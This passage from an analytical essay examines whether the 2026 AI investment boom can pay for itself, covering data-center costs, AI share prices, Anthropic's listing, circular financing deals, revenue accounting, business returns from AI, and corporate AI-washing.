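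The table covers one year's spending. If the four companies spent $740 billion every year on equipment that lasts five years, after five years they would have five sets of equipment to pay for at once. They would need about $1.7 trillion of revenue a year, 16 times the current revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Gartner (2026) made a similar calculation for the whole industry and concluded that data center owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their spending, financing costs and a 12% return. It expects them to receive no more than $3.6 trillion (Hong, 2026, *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*). As a result, owners may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of infrastructure, which means recording in their accounts that it is worth less than they paid. The consulting firm Bain found a similar gap (Cooter, 2026, *AI datacenter capex will far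 exceed forecast revenue through 2030*).

How long the equipment lasts could determine whether the industry is trillions of dollars short or close to breaking even. The estimates here spread Gartner's forecast of $6 trillion in spending evenly over its four years and use the same return and running costs as the table. If equipment lasts three years, owners need about $8.3 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030. That is close to Gartner's figure, though the match is rough because Gartner may treat running costs differently. Owners need $6.0 trillion if equipment lasts five years and $3.8 trillion if it lasts ten, because equipment bought in 2029 would then still have most of its working life ahead of it. The ten-year figure is barely more than the revenue Gartner expects them to get.

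A useful life of two or three years, Storm's figure, would therefore be ruinous. The large cloud companies generally assume in their accounts that servers last five or six years. Recent prices support the companies' assumption for now. Anthropic was paying a premium for capacity at short notice in the third quarter of 2026, and even old chips find customers in a shortage. If the shortage ends, owners will retire old chips as soon as the electricity to run them costs more than their work is worth.

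### A sensible bet for each company can be a bad bet for all

The calculations above treat the builders as one investor, but each company decides on its own. Suppose four companies compete for a market that will be worth $300 billion to a single winner, and each must spend $100 billion to compete. If each puts its own chance of winning at 40%, each expects an average return of $120 billion on its $100 billion. But together they spend $400 billion to win $300 billion, and their estimates add up to 160%, so at least some of them are too confident.

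Companies may overspend even without being overconfident. If a one-in-four chance at the prize is worth $75 billion to a company, and it expects to lose $50 billion of existing business by staying out, it can justify spending $100 billion because it has $125 billion at stake. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater for Google than the risk of investing too much. That can be true of Google and each of its rivals even if lower spending by all of them would be better for their shareholders as a group, many of whom own all of these companies through index funds.

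In the real market, several companies could earn a good return if demand grows. But even if each company's decision to spend was reasonable, the total may not have been, and people who defend the boom often overlook this difference.

### The fall in AI shares since June 2026

AI shares led a worldwide rally at the start of 2026 but began falling after June, and by late November some had lost half their value, 凤凰网 reported. The decline was uneven, and in October *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) still described many technology shares as having boomed that year.

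Wheatley reported on October 8 that Oracle's shares fell 5.5% and CoreWeave's fell 8% on news that OpenAI's annualized revenue was near $50 billion, not the $68 billion that investors had read about in August. The fall is strange because most of the difference came from how OpenAI counted sales through its partners, and customers had not paid any less. Investors either misunderstood the new figure or had relied on the larger one without asking what it measured. Either explanation is reason to doubt that share prices reflect careful forecasts of demand.

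By November 20 the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones Industrial Average had fallen at least 10% from their peaks, and Nvidia had just had its worst week since 2008, according to Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). The following Monday, Nvidia's shares rose nearly 30% after the company reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. That jump was a response to who runs the company, so it doesn't show how many people want AI.

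AI shares fell again on December 4 after news that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. Nvidia dropped 7.8%, and Oracle, which has large contracts with OpenAI, fell to its lowest price in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in one day of trading in Tokyo, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

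Investors were marking down AI companies in particular that day. Higher interest rates cannot explain the losses, because the yield on ten-year government bonds fell from 5.08% to 5.02%. Nor can a general panic, because more S&P 500 shares rose than fell. But Nvidia also had problems of its own. Senators had questioned Huang the day before about advanced chips that ended up in China, and a news report said the company would miss a deadline for filing its accounts.

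Some forecasters expect much worse. John Higgins of the research firm Capital Economics saw "plenty of signs" in September that AI was in the late stages of a bubble, according to CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?*. The firm's best guess was that the bubble would begin to burst in 2027 and the S&P 500 would fall at least 20% from its peak that year. Its economists thought leading AI companies' expected earnings growth looked stretched compared with US economic growth, much as in the dot-com years.

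*One AI bubble has already burst* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Higgins had also concluded in March that the AI stock bubble of late 2025 had burst and that a rarer kind was still growing. The two statements can both be true if he meant different bubbles. Still, anyone who had sold in March would have missed the rally through June, and a "best guess" about the year a bubble will burst deserves little weight. Capital Economics' comparison of earnings growth with economic growth is more useful because it applies whatever the date.

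### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's share price is the most direct measure of how investors value future AI demand, since the company does little besides AI. It listed on Nasdaq on November 19 and raised $93.5 billion, including the extra shares its underwriters chose to buy. The previous record for an initial public offering was the $85.7 billion SpaceX raised in June.

| Date | Anthropic's share price | Compared with the offer price of $83 |
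|---|---|---|
| November 19, opening | $111.50 | Up 34% |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | Up 17% |
| November 24, lowest point | $75.61 | Down 9% |
| November 24, close | $81.91 | Down 1% |
| December 3, close | Record, so above $97.17 | Up more than 17% |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) gives the first-day figures, and Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026) gives those for November 24. 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026) reports the record close, after a one-day rise of 8.3%.

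Anthropic's shares lost 32% of their value between the opening trade and the low point three trading days later, far too quickly for its customers to have changed much. Under the pricing formula, investors need only lower their forecast of long-term growth by about two percentage points to produce such a fall. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reports that one analyst called the drop "the real price discovery," while three brokerage firms kept their positive view of the company.

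The recovery also reflects buying by index funds, not just optimism about demand. These funds have to buy a company's shares once it joins their index, whatever the price. The research firm Intropic estimated that they could buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, Reuters reported. At the offer price, 30% would cost about $28 billion. Anthropic joined the index provider MSCI's global indexes at the close on November 30, three days before the record.

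Even so, Anthropic reached a record one day before Oracle hit a three-year low. Investors who had lost faith in AI altogether would have sold both. Investors seem to have decided that the demand is real, but that OpenAI and the companies that built data centers for it may get less of that demand than they had planned for.

### What the optimists expect

Optimists see this sorting of companies as healthy. David Lebovitz of JPMorgan said that markets once had a "blind enthusiasm for all things AI" but were now distinguishing between companies, business models and ways of raising money (Mathis, 2026, *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?*). If investors stop funding the weakest projects early, the boom could slow without a crash.

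They also point to orders. The largest cloud companies had contracts worth about $1.7 trillion for services not yet delivered at the end of June 2026, 151% more than a year earlier, according to Citi figures that the Software Strategies Blog cites. Oracle reported another $664 billion. These contracts answer the complaint that companies are building for customers who may never come. But Anthropic alone has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power from its suppliers, so a large part of these orders probably comes from AI companies that must themselves find the money, and the contracts are worth little if those companies cannot pay.

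The big builders can also delay projects, cut budgets and rent spare capacity to others, as 凤凰网 points out. They have large profits from advertising and software, while many dot-com companies had no other business to support them. This makes Alphabet and Microsoft much less likely to fail, but Nvidia loses a sale when Microsoft delays a project, and CoreWeave has no advertising business to support it.

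The optimists' most ambitious argument is that AI will soon do far more valuable work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at the research group METR found that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They measured a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. They predicted that AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years if the trend continued and held for real work.

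The four companies would need about $1.7 trillion of revenue a year if they kept spending at the 2026 rate on equipment that lasts five years. If customers keep half of what AI saves or earns them and pay the other half to suppliers, AI would have to produce $3.4 trillion of benefits a year. That is about 3% of the world's yearly output of roughly $120 trillion, a modest share for a technology that could do a large part of all office work.

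But suppliers may not get their half. Several companies sell similar models, and if they compete hard on price, customers will keep most of the benefit. OpenAI's sales stalled just as it was releasing a more advanced model, so better technology does not necessarily earn its maker more money.

Rapid progress can also either help or hurt the owners of data centers. Better models attract more customers, and more efficient software lets an old chip do more work. But if progress includes much better chips, the old ones lose value sooner, and the owners need more revenue each year to get their money back. They would do best if models improved quickly while chips improved slowly, but that combination is not guaranteed.

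## How much of AI revenue comes from lasting customer demand

The owners of data centers can recover their money only if customers keep paying for AI for years. Some of today's AI revenue is investors' money passing from one AI company to another, so skeptics doubt that customers will. A larger share of the orders that cloud companies have signed for future years depends on the same kind of money. But most of Anthropic's revenue appears to come from businesses that could stop paying at short notice and have so far chosen to buy more. How much those businesses gain from AI is less certain.

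### How one dollar becomes three dollars of revenue

Suppose a venture fund invests $1 in a start-up that sells an AI programming tool. The start-up spends the dollar on access to a model, the model's developer spends it renting servers, and the cloud company that owns the servers spends it on chips. The start-up does not record the investment as revenue, because it gave the fund shares in exchange, but the developer, the cloud company and the chipmaker each record $1. Together they report $3 of AI revenue before anyone outside the industry has bought anything.

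Real companies keep some of the money for salaries and other costs. With invented but more realistic shares, the same dollar produces about a third as much revenue:

| Step | Amount paid | Revenue recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Fund buys shares in the start-up | $1.00 | None |
| Start-up pays the model developer | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Developer pays the cloud company | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Cloud company pays the chipmaker | $0.15 | $0.15 |
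| Total | | $1.05 |

Every supply chain counts money several times in this way, so the repetition is not in itself a sign of a bubble. A miller and a baker, for example, both record revenue from the same wheat. How long the revenue can last depends on where the money first came from. An employer that buys the programming tool out of its profits can keep paying for as long as the tool is useful, while payments from a venture fund end when its managers decide to stop investing.

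Most start-ups spend money from both customers and investors. If a start-up charges customers $1 for a service and pays an AI developer $1.50 in model fees, its investors cover the other 50 cents. Without them, it would have to raise its price by half or buy less from the developer. The developer records $1.50 in revenue wherever the money came from, so its accounts don't show how much of its revenue depends on venture capital.

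Nobody has published the share of AI revenue that comes from AI companies spending investors' money, but it could be substantial. American AI companies raised roughly $427 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and about $200 billion of that went to companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic. If those companies had spent 5% of the $200 billion on Anthropic's models, they would have accounted for $10 billion, or 30%, of Anthropic's revenue in the period. The true share is probably lower, because many of them train their own models or build robots, and start-ups usually take more than a year to spend what they raise.

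### A circular deal, step by step

In circular financing, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer that then buys from the supplier. Amazon's April 2026 deal with Anthropic, whose terms the investment firm InterCapital describes, is a clear example:

1. Amazon pays $5 billion for Anthropic shares and may invest up to $20 billion more. Anthropic has more cash but no additional revenue.
2. Anthropic promises to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. Amazon has a large order but records no revenue yet.
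3. Anthropic uses Amazon's servers and pays for them. Amazon now records the payments as revenue.
4. Anthropic uses the servers to run its models for customers, whose payments help cover Amazon's bill.
5. Other investors pay more for Anthropic's shares, and Amazon records a gain on the shares it owns.

Even if Amazon invests the full $25 billion, Anthropic will have to find most of the promised revenue, at least $75 billion, elsewhere. Amazon's money could cover a much larger share at first. If Anthropic spent $10 billion in the first year, Amazon's initial $5 billion would cover half of it. Circular deals can therefore make a supplier's early sales look better than they are, but its later sales depend on whether the customer finds customers of its own.

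An investor's paper gain on a stake in an AI company can be larger than the investment. Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic stake by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the quarterly report quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). This gain was not revenue or cash, and it came from the price other investors were willing to pay for Anthropic. Investors who then bought Amazon's shares because its profits had risen would have been relying on other investors' optimism about AI.

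### The size of these deals

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined 14 publicly disclosed circular deals made since 2023 in its October 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report*. The deals involved about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. Two IMF officials gave the same figures in their summary of the findings, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026).

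The $1.4 trillion in circular AI deals consists of promises to buy services and chips in later years, so it has not yet been recorded as revenue. Money from the investors in these deals would cover only part of those purchases. The equity and debt add up to $950 billion, so even if the AI companies spent all of it with the suppliers that financed them, they would still need $450 billion from customers or other investors. The gap is probably wider, since only about $320 billion of the debt is owed by the companies receiving the money, according to Stan (2026), in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*.

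The count may also miss some deals. Quartz (2026) reported that the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, warned that companies often disclose the terms of circular deals poorly and may pledge the same asset more than once. If a company borrows from two lenders against the same chips, each lender may believe it can recover its money by selling them, but the chips may be worth enough to repay only one.

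The IMF's main worry is what it calls wrong-way risk, which means that a supplier's losses happen at the same time. Suppose a cloud company owns $10 billion of shares in an AI developer and expects the developer to buy $30 billion of services. If the developer loses its customers, the cloud company loses both the value of its shares and the orders. Without the investment, it would lose only the orders. It also has to find new users for its servers, probably while other developers are cutting back too.

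Stan reported that a few AI companies account for most of the financing and the promises, so trouble at one of them could affect several suppliers. In April 2026, the IMF judged that circular financing had a modest effect on financial stability at the time. By October, it considered a fall in AI shares and debt one of the three main risks to markets, and thought circular deals could make such a fall worse. It did not claim that these deals had created the boom.

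### The suppliers' defense

Suppliers have long lent to their customers. Car manufacturers lend people money to buy cars, and aircraft makers sometimes help airlines pay for planes. An AI developer may have fast-growing sales but too short a history to borrow cheaply from a bank. A cloud company knows more than a bank about the developer's use of servers, and it needs firm orders before it spends years building data centers.

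The defense is strongest when capacity is scarce. If other buyers would have taken the same chips at the same price, the supplier's investment affected who got the chips but not how many it sold. Anthropic was willing to pay a premium for computing power at short notice in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests that there were other buyers. In November 2025 Nvidia told analysts that it did not rely on financing customers to increase sales, and that the companies it had invested in earned most of their revenue from outside customers.

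But the shortage may end long before a ten-year contract does. During the dot-com boom, Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, lent its customers billions of dollars. Many of those customers failed after telecom companies built too much network capacity, and Lucent lost both the loans and the sales. A supplier can fairly say it has financed real demand if it could sell the same capacity to somebody else, but nobody can know whether that will be true of servers due in 2030.

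### OpenAI's $70 billion and $50 billion

OpenAI's annualized revenue appeared to fall from $70 billion in September 2026 to $50 billion in October because the October figure excludes the share of sales that goes to the company's partners. When a customer pays $1 to use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI counts only its share, about 20 cents, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

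Anthropic reports the full amount. Accountants call this gross revenue, and they call a company's own share net revenue. American accounting rules allow either method, depending on the company's role in the sale. Accounting professor Francine McKenna told Mills that it matters who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic treats itself as the seller and the cloud company as a distributor, while OpenAI treats Microsoft as the seller.

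If OpenAI keeps 20 cents of each dollar of partner sales, the $20 billion difference between the two accounting methods is the other 80 cents, so its partner sales come to about $25 billion a year. OpenAI would count $5 billion of this as revenue under its own method and all $25 billion under Anthropic's. Its direct sales would be $45 billion either way. The estimate is rough because OpenAI uses the net method for only some of its partner sales.

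Wheatley reported that OpenAI told investors its annualized revenue had grown by 77% during the third quarter. The stall came later, in October and November.

Gross revenue is the better measure of customer demand for AI because it includes everything customers paid. Net revenue better shows how much OpenAI has left to cover its own bills. Net figures are also safer for estimating the size of the whole industry, because adding the gross revenue of AI developers to that of cloud companies counts many sales twice.

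### Anthropic's largest customers

Two customers each supplied about $550 million, or 12%, of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to a draft prospectus described in *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026). Anthropic did not name them, but some investors had earlier guessed that its two largest customers were Cursor, a start-up that makes a programming tool, and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's competing product.

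If the guess is right, these customers could easily buy less from Anthropic, because both products also offer models from its rivals. Cursor has also raised a lot of venture capital, so some of its payments to Anthropic may have been made with investors' money. But both companies resell the models to programmers. If Cursor dropped Anthropic's models, programmers who prefer them could buy them directly, and Anthropic would keep that part of the revenue.

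The 2025 shares are weak evidence about 2026 because Anthropic has grown so much since. The two customers together paid Anthropic about $1.1 billion in all of 2025, roughly what it sold every six days in the third quarter of 2026. They could be as important as before only if their spending had grown as fast as other customers' spending.

Anthropic's contracts are a bigger weakness than its dependence on two customers, because many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). About 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. At the end of June, Anthropic had yet to deliver about $10.8 billion of services under signed contracts, which is less than two months of sales at the third-quarter rate. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How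 Anthropic makes money* called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual."

Anthropic's own commitments last much longer. 程 reported that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $518 billion on computing over ten years and cannot cancel 80% of that. Spread evenly, that 80% comes to about $41 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year in the third quarter, so if sales fell by about 40%, these payments would take all of its revenue. Kahn later counted up to $750 billion in commitments, including leased chips.

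Anthropic would have time to adjust. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand in October, enough to pay the $41 billion a year for about three years without selling anything. It is also trying to get business customers to sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending in exchange for lower prices. These contracts would make its revenue more secure but a less reliable sign of demand, because customers would be committing to pay for AI they might not use.

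### Whether AI companies sell below cost

Customers may want AI at today's prices but not at prices that cover its cost. For Anthropic, the evidence is fairly reassuring. Serving its customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. A year earlier, the figure was roughly 85 cents, judging by the growth rates Kahn gives.

The 15 cents leaves out some of the cost of reaching customers because, as Futurum points out, Anthropic records its cloud partners' share of sales under sales and marketing, not under the cost of serving customers. An average can also hide losses on individual products, such as fixed-price monthly subscriptions that a few people use very heavily. Still, the hidden losses would have to be very large to raise the average from 15 cents to a dollar.

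Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for future models in the same six months, four times what it spent on serving customers. It earned $1.35 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing for both purposes combined. Kahn also reports Anthropic's own figure of more than $2, which must be based on a narrower definition of computing costs or a different period.

If competition forced Anthropic to halve its prices and usage did not rise, its half-year revenue would fall from $16.3 billion to $8.1 billion, leaving $5.7 billion after the cost of serving customers. Anthropic could keep its existing models running, but it would have to draw on its cash to pay for research computing. If it cut that research instead, it might lose customers to rivals with newer models, so even a company that charges well above its running costs may need investors to stay competitive.

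OpenAI has not published comparable figures. Its spending of about $2.35 per dollar of revenue covers research and service for hundreds of millions of free users, so it doesn't show whether the company serves paying customers at a loss. Many AI start-ups are in a weaker position than either company because they must pay the developers' prices and compete with the developers' own products.

The research firm Forrester expects businesses to feel more pressure from AI costs once the developers publish their accounts. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* argues that investors will want to know what AI really costs to run, and notes that many businesses cannot work out how much they spend on it in total. However, Anthropic's accounts suggest that it does not need to raise its prices sharply, and its prospectus warns investors that it may have to lower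 them.

### Whether businesses gain enough to keep paying

The best-known evidence that businesses gain little from AI is *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project that develops technology for connecting AI agents. The report stated that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI, though news coverage often changed this to 95% of pilot projects having failed. NANDA's researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior managers at conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects.

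The report's own figures do not support the claim about pilots. For AI tools built for a particular task, 60% of organizations had looked into one, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into use with a lasting effect on productivity or profit. So one in four organizations that ran a pilot succeeded, and the 80% that didn't run one can't be counted as failures. General chatbots did much better, with 40% of organizations putting them into use.

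Critics, including the research firm Futuriom, also objected to the small sample. Five percent of 52 organizations is fewer than three. Even if the researchers had chosen the organizations at random, three successes in 52 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 16%. But the sample was not random, and the researchers relied on interviews rather than company accounts. NANDA also had an interest in the conclusion, because its report recommended the kind of connected AI agents that the project develops.

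NANDA's report also contains evidence of demand. Only 40% of the companies had bought an official chatbot subscription, but employees at more than 90% of them regularly used personal AI tools for work. Those employees must have found the tools useful, even if their employers saw no effect on profits.

Businesses still complained about returns in 2026. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) reports that the consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI and concluded that "the value didn't arrive." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called companies' concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far." But Anthropic's sales grew by almost half in the quarter after the article was published. Most of its customers pay for what they use and can leave quickly, so widespread disappointment should have reduced sales within months.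 Sales did grow more slowly that quarter than before, which could be an early sign of disappointment, although a shortage of computing power and price cuts also held sales back.

Studies of programmers give a more precise picture, and programming is one of the main things businesses buy AI for. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double. The share of changes that were later reversed did not rise, so the extra code does not seem to have been careless.

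The number of pull requests is a poor measure of value, especially when managers have told people to produce twice as many, because a developer can split one change into two without doing more work. The company may also have been unusually keen on AI, so its results may not apply to firms that only offer their staff a subscription.

According to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before. Testing, reviewing and deciding what to build still took people's time, and some of the additional code may have been unnecessary.

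A 30% increase in releases could still be well worth paying for. Suppose a company spends $200,000 a year on a developer, whose usual releases are worth that much, and another $12,000 on the AI the developer uses. If the additional releases were as valuable as the usual ones, they would be worth $60,000 a year, five times the cost of the AI. The company would break even if they were worth only a fifth of that. Downloads did not keep up with releases, so some of the additional releases were probably worth much less than the usual ones. Few companies can measure the value of a single release, so some will keep paying for AI that loses them money, and others will cancel AI that was worth its cost.

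## Why companies add AI to their products

Businesses choose to buy AI programming tools, but many people first came across AI in a product they already used, such as a word processor. The product's maker may have added AI because customers wanted it, because a rival had it, or because investors pay more for shares in an AI company. The prospect of a higher share price explains much of what companies say about AI but less of what they build, because established companies gain little from talking about AI, while a growing number of customers pay extra for products that include it.

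### Adding ".com" to a company's name

The dot-com boom was an unusually good test of whether investors reward a label, because a new name costs almost nothing and doesn't change what a company sells. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied 95 companies that took internet-style names between June 1998 and July 1999. It measured each company's abnormal return, the part of a share's gain that wider market movements don't explain.

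Over the ten days surrounding the announcement, the abnormal returns added up to about 74%. In a flat market, a company worth $20 million would have been worth almost $35 million at the end of those ten days. Companies with little internet business gained about as much as real internet companies. Cooper and colleagues concluded that "a mere association with the Internet seems enough" to raise a company's value.

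A company that had never sold anything online might have been using its new name to announce that it was about to start, which could justify part of the gain. Managers also choose when to rename a company, and some may have had other good news in the same ten days.

Cooper and colleagues found no sign that the gains faded afterward, but the companies in their sample changed their names before the crash of 2000. *The Game of the Name*, a later working paper by Rau and others, found that shares of companies that removed ".com" from their names after the crash had abnormal returns of about 70% over 60 days. It's hard to see how adding the label and removing it could both have made a company so much more valuable. Investors' changing tastes seem to explain much of both results, though some of the companies that dropped the label may have left a failing business at the same time.

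Managers in 1999 could see that share prices rose after companies changed their names, which gave them an obvious reason to do the same. But share prices don't show why any particular manager changed a company's name, since a company that moved its business online would also have wanted a new one.

### A shoe company becomes an AI company

In April 2026, Allbirds, a maker of wool sneakers, announced that it would become an AI computing company called NewBird AI. Its shares rose 582% in one day to $16.99, CBS News reported. They fell to about $12 the next day, according to *Allbirds stock tumbles after nearly 600% rally*, but were still at almost five times their price before the announcement.

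The jump helped Allbirds, which needed money. The company was worth $21.7 million before the announcement and $159 million after it, and it planned to raise $50 million. If it had sold $50 million of new shares at the old price, the buyers would have owned about 70% of the company, compared with about 24% at the new price.

*Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June the company had changed its name again, to Smartbird, and doubled its financing to $100 million, but had no customers or data centers. Since no customers had asked Allbirds for computing power, access to investors' money is by far the most likely motive. Neil Saunders, a retail analyst, told CBS News that Allbirds was using the shell of its old business to raise capital, and that its expertise in AI was unclear.

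Allbirds is an extreme case, though. A few traders can move the share price of a $22 million company, and Allbirds was replacing its product rather than adding AI to it. *From wool sneakers to GPUs* (Wahba, 2026) reports that much larger companies, including Walmart and United Airlines, have also promoted their use of AI to impress Wall Street, and that some have raised their share prices by doing so. To find out how much a typical established company gains, researchers have to study hundreds of them.

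### What companies gain by talking about AI

Listed companies discuss their quarterly results with investors on earnings calls. Mentions of AI on these calls surged in 2025, according to *Earnings calls citing ‘AI’ surge in 2025 as ‘uncertainty’ mentions fade* (Estrada, 2025). *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) shows that Chinese companies also began to mention AI much more often after ChatGPT's release.

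*AI Washing* (Li, 2025) is the most detailed study of whether talking about AI benefits companies. It covers 721 American companies outside the technology industry that had talked about AI at least once, from 2016 to mid-2024. Li measured talk by counting AI terms in managers' prepared remarks on earnings calls, using ChatGPT to keep only passages about current AI work inside the company. The measure of action was the share of jobs that involved AI, which Li estimated from employees' online résumés.

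When a company talked about AI one standard deviation more, its abnormal return over the three days around an earnings announcement was about 0.25 percentage points higher. (Li writes 0.25 basis points, a hundredth as much, but the other figures in the same table make sense only as percentage points.) One standard deviation is a large difference in this sample, larger than the gap between a company that doesn't mention AI and one that talks about it more than 95% of the others do.

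The gain didn't last for companies that had no AI staff in the following year. This table combines Li's estimates to show the effect of one standard deviation more AI talk on abnormal returns, in percentage points:

| Period | Companies with AI staff | Companies with no AI staff in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Three days around the announcement | +0.25 | +0.13 |
| 180 days | +0.87 | −0.01 |
| 270 days | +1.47 | −0.57 |
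| 360 days | +1.39 | −1.16 |

The difference between the two groups is statistically significant only in the last two rows. Funds that specialize in AI companies also seem to have noticed empty talk. More of them bought shares in companies that talked about AI, but not in those that hired nobody.

These results have some weaknesses. Li's table relates each return to talk in the previous quarter, which investors had already heard, so the short-term gain may not be a reaction to the talk itself. Also, a company can now add AI to its products without hiring AI specialists, by paying OpenAI or Anthropic for access to a model. Li tried to exclude companies that relied on outside suppliers, but some that look like empty talkers may still have been using AI. This could also help explain why talk predicted hiring before 2019 but not afterward.

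A gain of 0.25% is tiny next to the 74% that companies got for adding ".com". For a company worth $5 billion, it comes to $12.5 million. That is enough to encourage a few sentences about AI in a speech, but it would not pay for rebuilding a major product, so it probably doesn't explain expensive development.

Li also offers some evidence about motive. After ChatGPT's release, companies whose chief executives had the most to gain from a higher share price increased their AI talk by about 0.9 standard deviations more than companies whose chief executives had the least to gain. The difference in AI hiring was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The two groups had followed similar trends before ChatGPT, which makes it more likely that the executives' incentives mattered. But chief executives with valuable shareholdings tend to run large companies, which may have had more AI projects to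 talk about. Li adjusts for company size, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Other studies find a connection between AI and share prices without showing which causes which. *How Do AI Focus and Management Stance Influence the Valuation* (Kanzian and Klotzke, 2026), a student project on S&P 500 companies, found that companies whose annual reports gave more attention to AI had higher market values relative to their assets. It found no short-term abnormal return from an optimistic tone about AI. Blue Bridge, an AI start-up, analysed 275 annual reports and found that shares did better when companies described their AI plans in detail, CFO Dive reported. Successful companies may have more money to spend on AI and more to say about it, and Blue Bridge has an interest in persuading companies that AI pays.

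### False claims about AI

Some companies have claimed to use AI when people were doing the work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, has brought several cases against such companies, and the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has brought others.

| Company | What it claimed | What the authorities said was true |
|---|---|---|
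| Nate, a shopping app | AI completed online purchases without human help | Contractors, many of them in the Philippines, completed the purchases by hand |
| Presto Automation, a supplier to restaurants | AI took drive-through orders and removed the need for human order-takers | The vast majority of orders needed human help |
| Delphia, an investment adviser | AI used its clients' data to choose investments | Delphia had no such system |
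| DoNotPay, a legal service | Its chatbot was "the world's first robot lawyer" | DoNotPay had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a lawyer |

In April 2025 prosecutors charged Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud, alleging that he had raised more than $40 million from investors while the app's actual automation rate was effectively zero. Presto settled with the SEC in January 2025 without admitting or denying the agency's findings, and paid no fine. Delphia paid $225,000 in 2024, and DoNotPay later paid $193,000.

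Nate's claim about AI mattered much more to its investors than to its shoppers, who could receive their goods whether a computer or a person placed the order. Investors had reason to care because software can handle another thousand orders at little extra cost, while a company that relies on contractors has to pay for more of them.

Restaurants, by contrast, would have bought Presto's product partly to save on wages, and DoNotPay aimed its claim at customers. Both companies must have expected buyers to find AI attractive. The number of cases can't show whether companies lie more often to investors or to customers, because the SEC can act only when somebody has misled investors, and no authority catches every false claim.

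### How many customers pay for AI in office software

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office programs such as Word, Excel and Outlook, is a good test of whether customers want AI in products they already use. Microsoft sells it to businesses as an extra, at a list price of $30 per person per month, so a business can keep the programs without buying Copilot.

| When Microsoft reported the figure | Paid Copilot seats | Share of business seats for Microsoft 365 |
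|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 15 million | 3.3% |
| April 2026 | 20 million | About 4.4% |
| July 2026 | Over 30 million | About 7% |

Over two and a half years after Copilot went on sale, more than nine in ten people whose employers could have bought it for them did not have it. But the number of paid seats doubled in six months. The January figures come from TechRadar's *Barely any Microsoft 365 users are actually paying for Copilot*, and the later seat counts come from Foley (2026), *Microsoft: Expect Capacity Constraints*.

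Vivek (2026) took the first view in *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* in early July, when the latest figure was below 4.5%. Three weeks later, Microsoft announced that it had added 10 million Copilot seats in a quarter. It gave no new seat count in October (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Companies like to publish impressive numbers, so the missing count may mean that growth had slowed. By then, Microsoft 365 itself had 470 million business seats (Redmond, 2026, *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*).

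At the list price, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year. Foley reports that many customers get discounts of 20% to 40%, and if all of them did, the total would be between $6.5 billion and $8.6 billion. Those are large sales for a new product, but Microsoft expects its capital spending to reach $170 billion in the year to June 2027, mostly for data centers and their chips. Most of that capacity has to generate revenue from other uses, mainly serving cloud customers.

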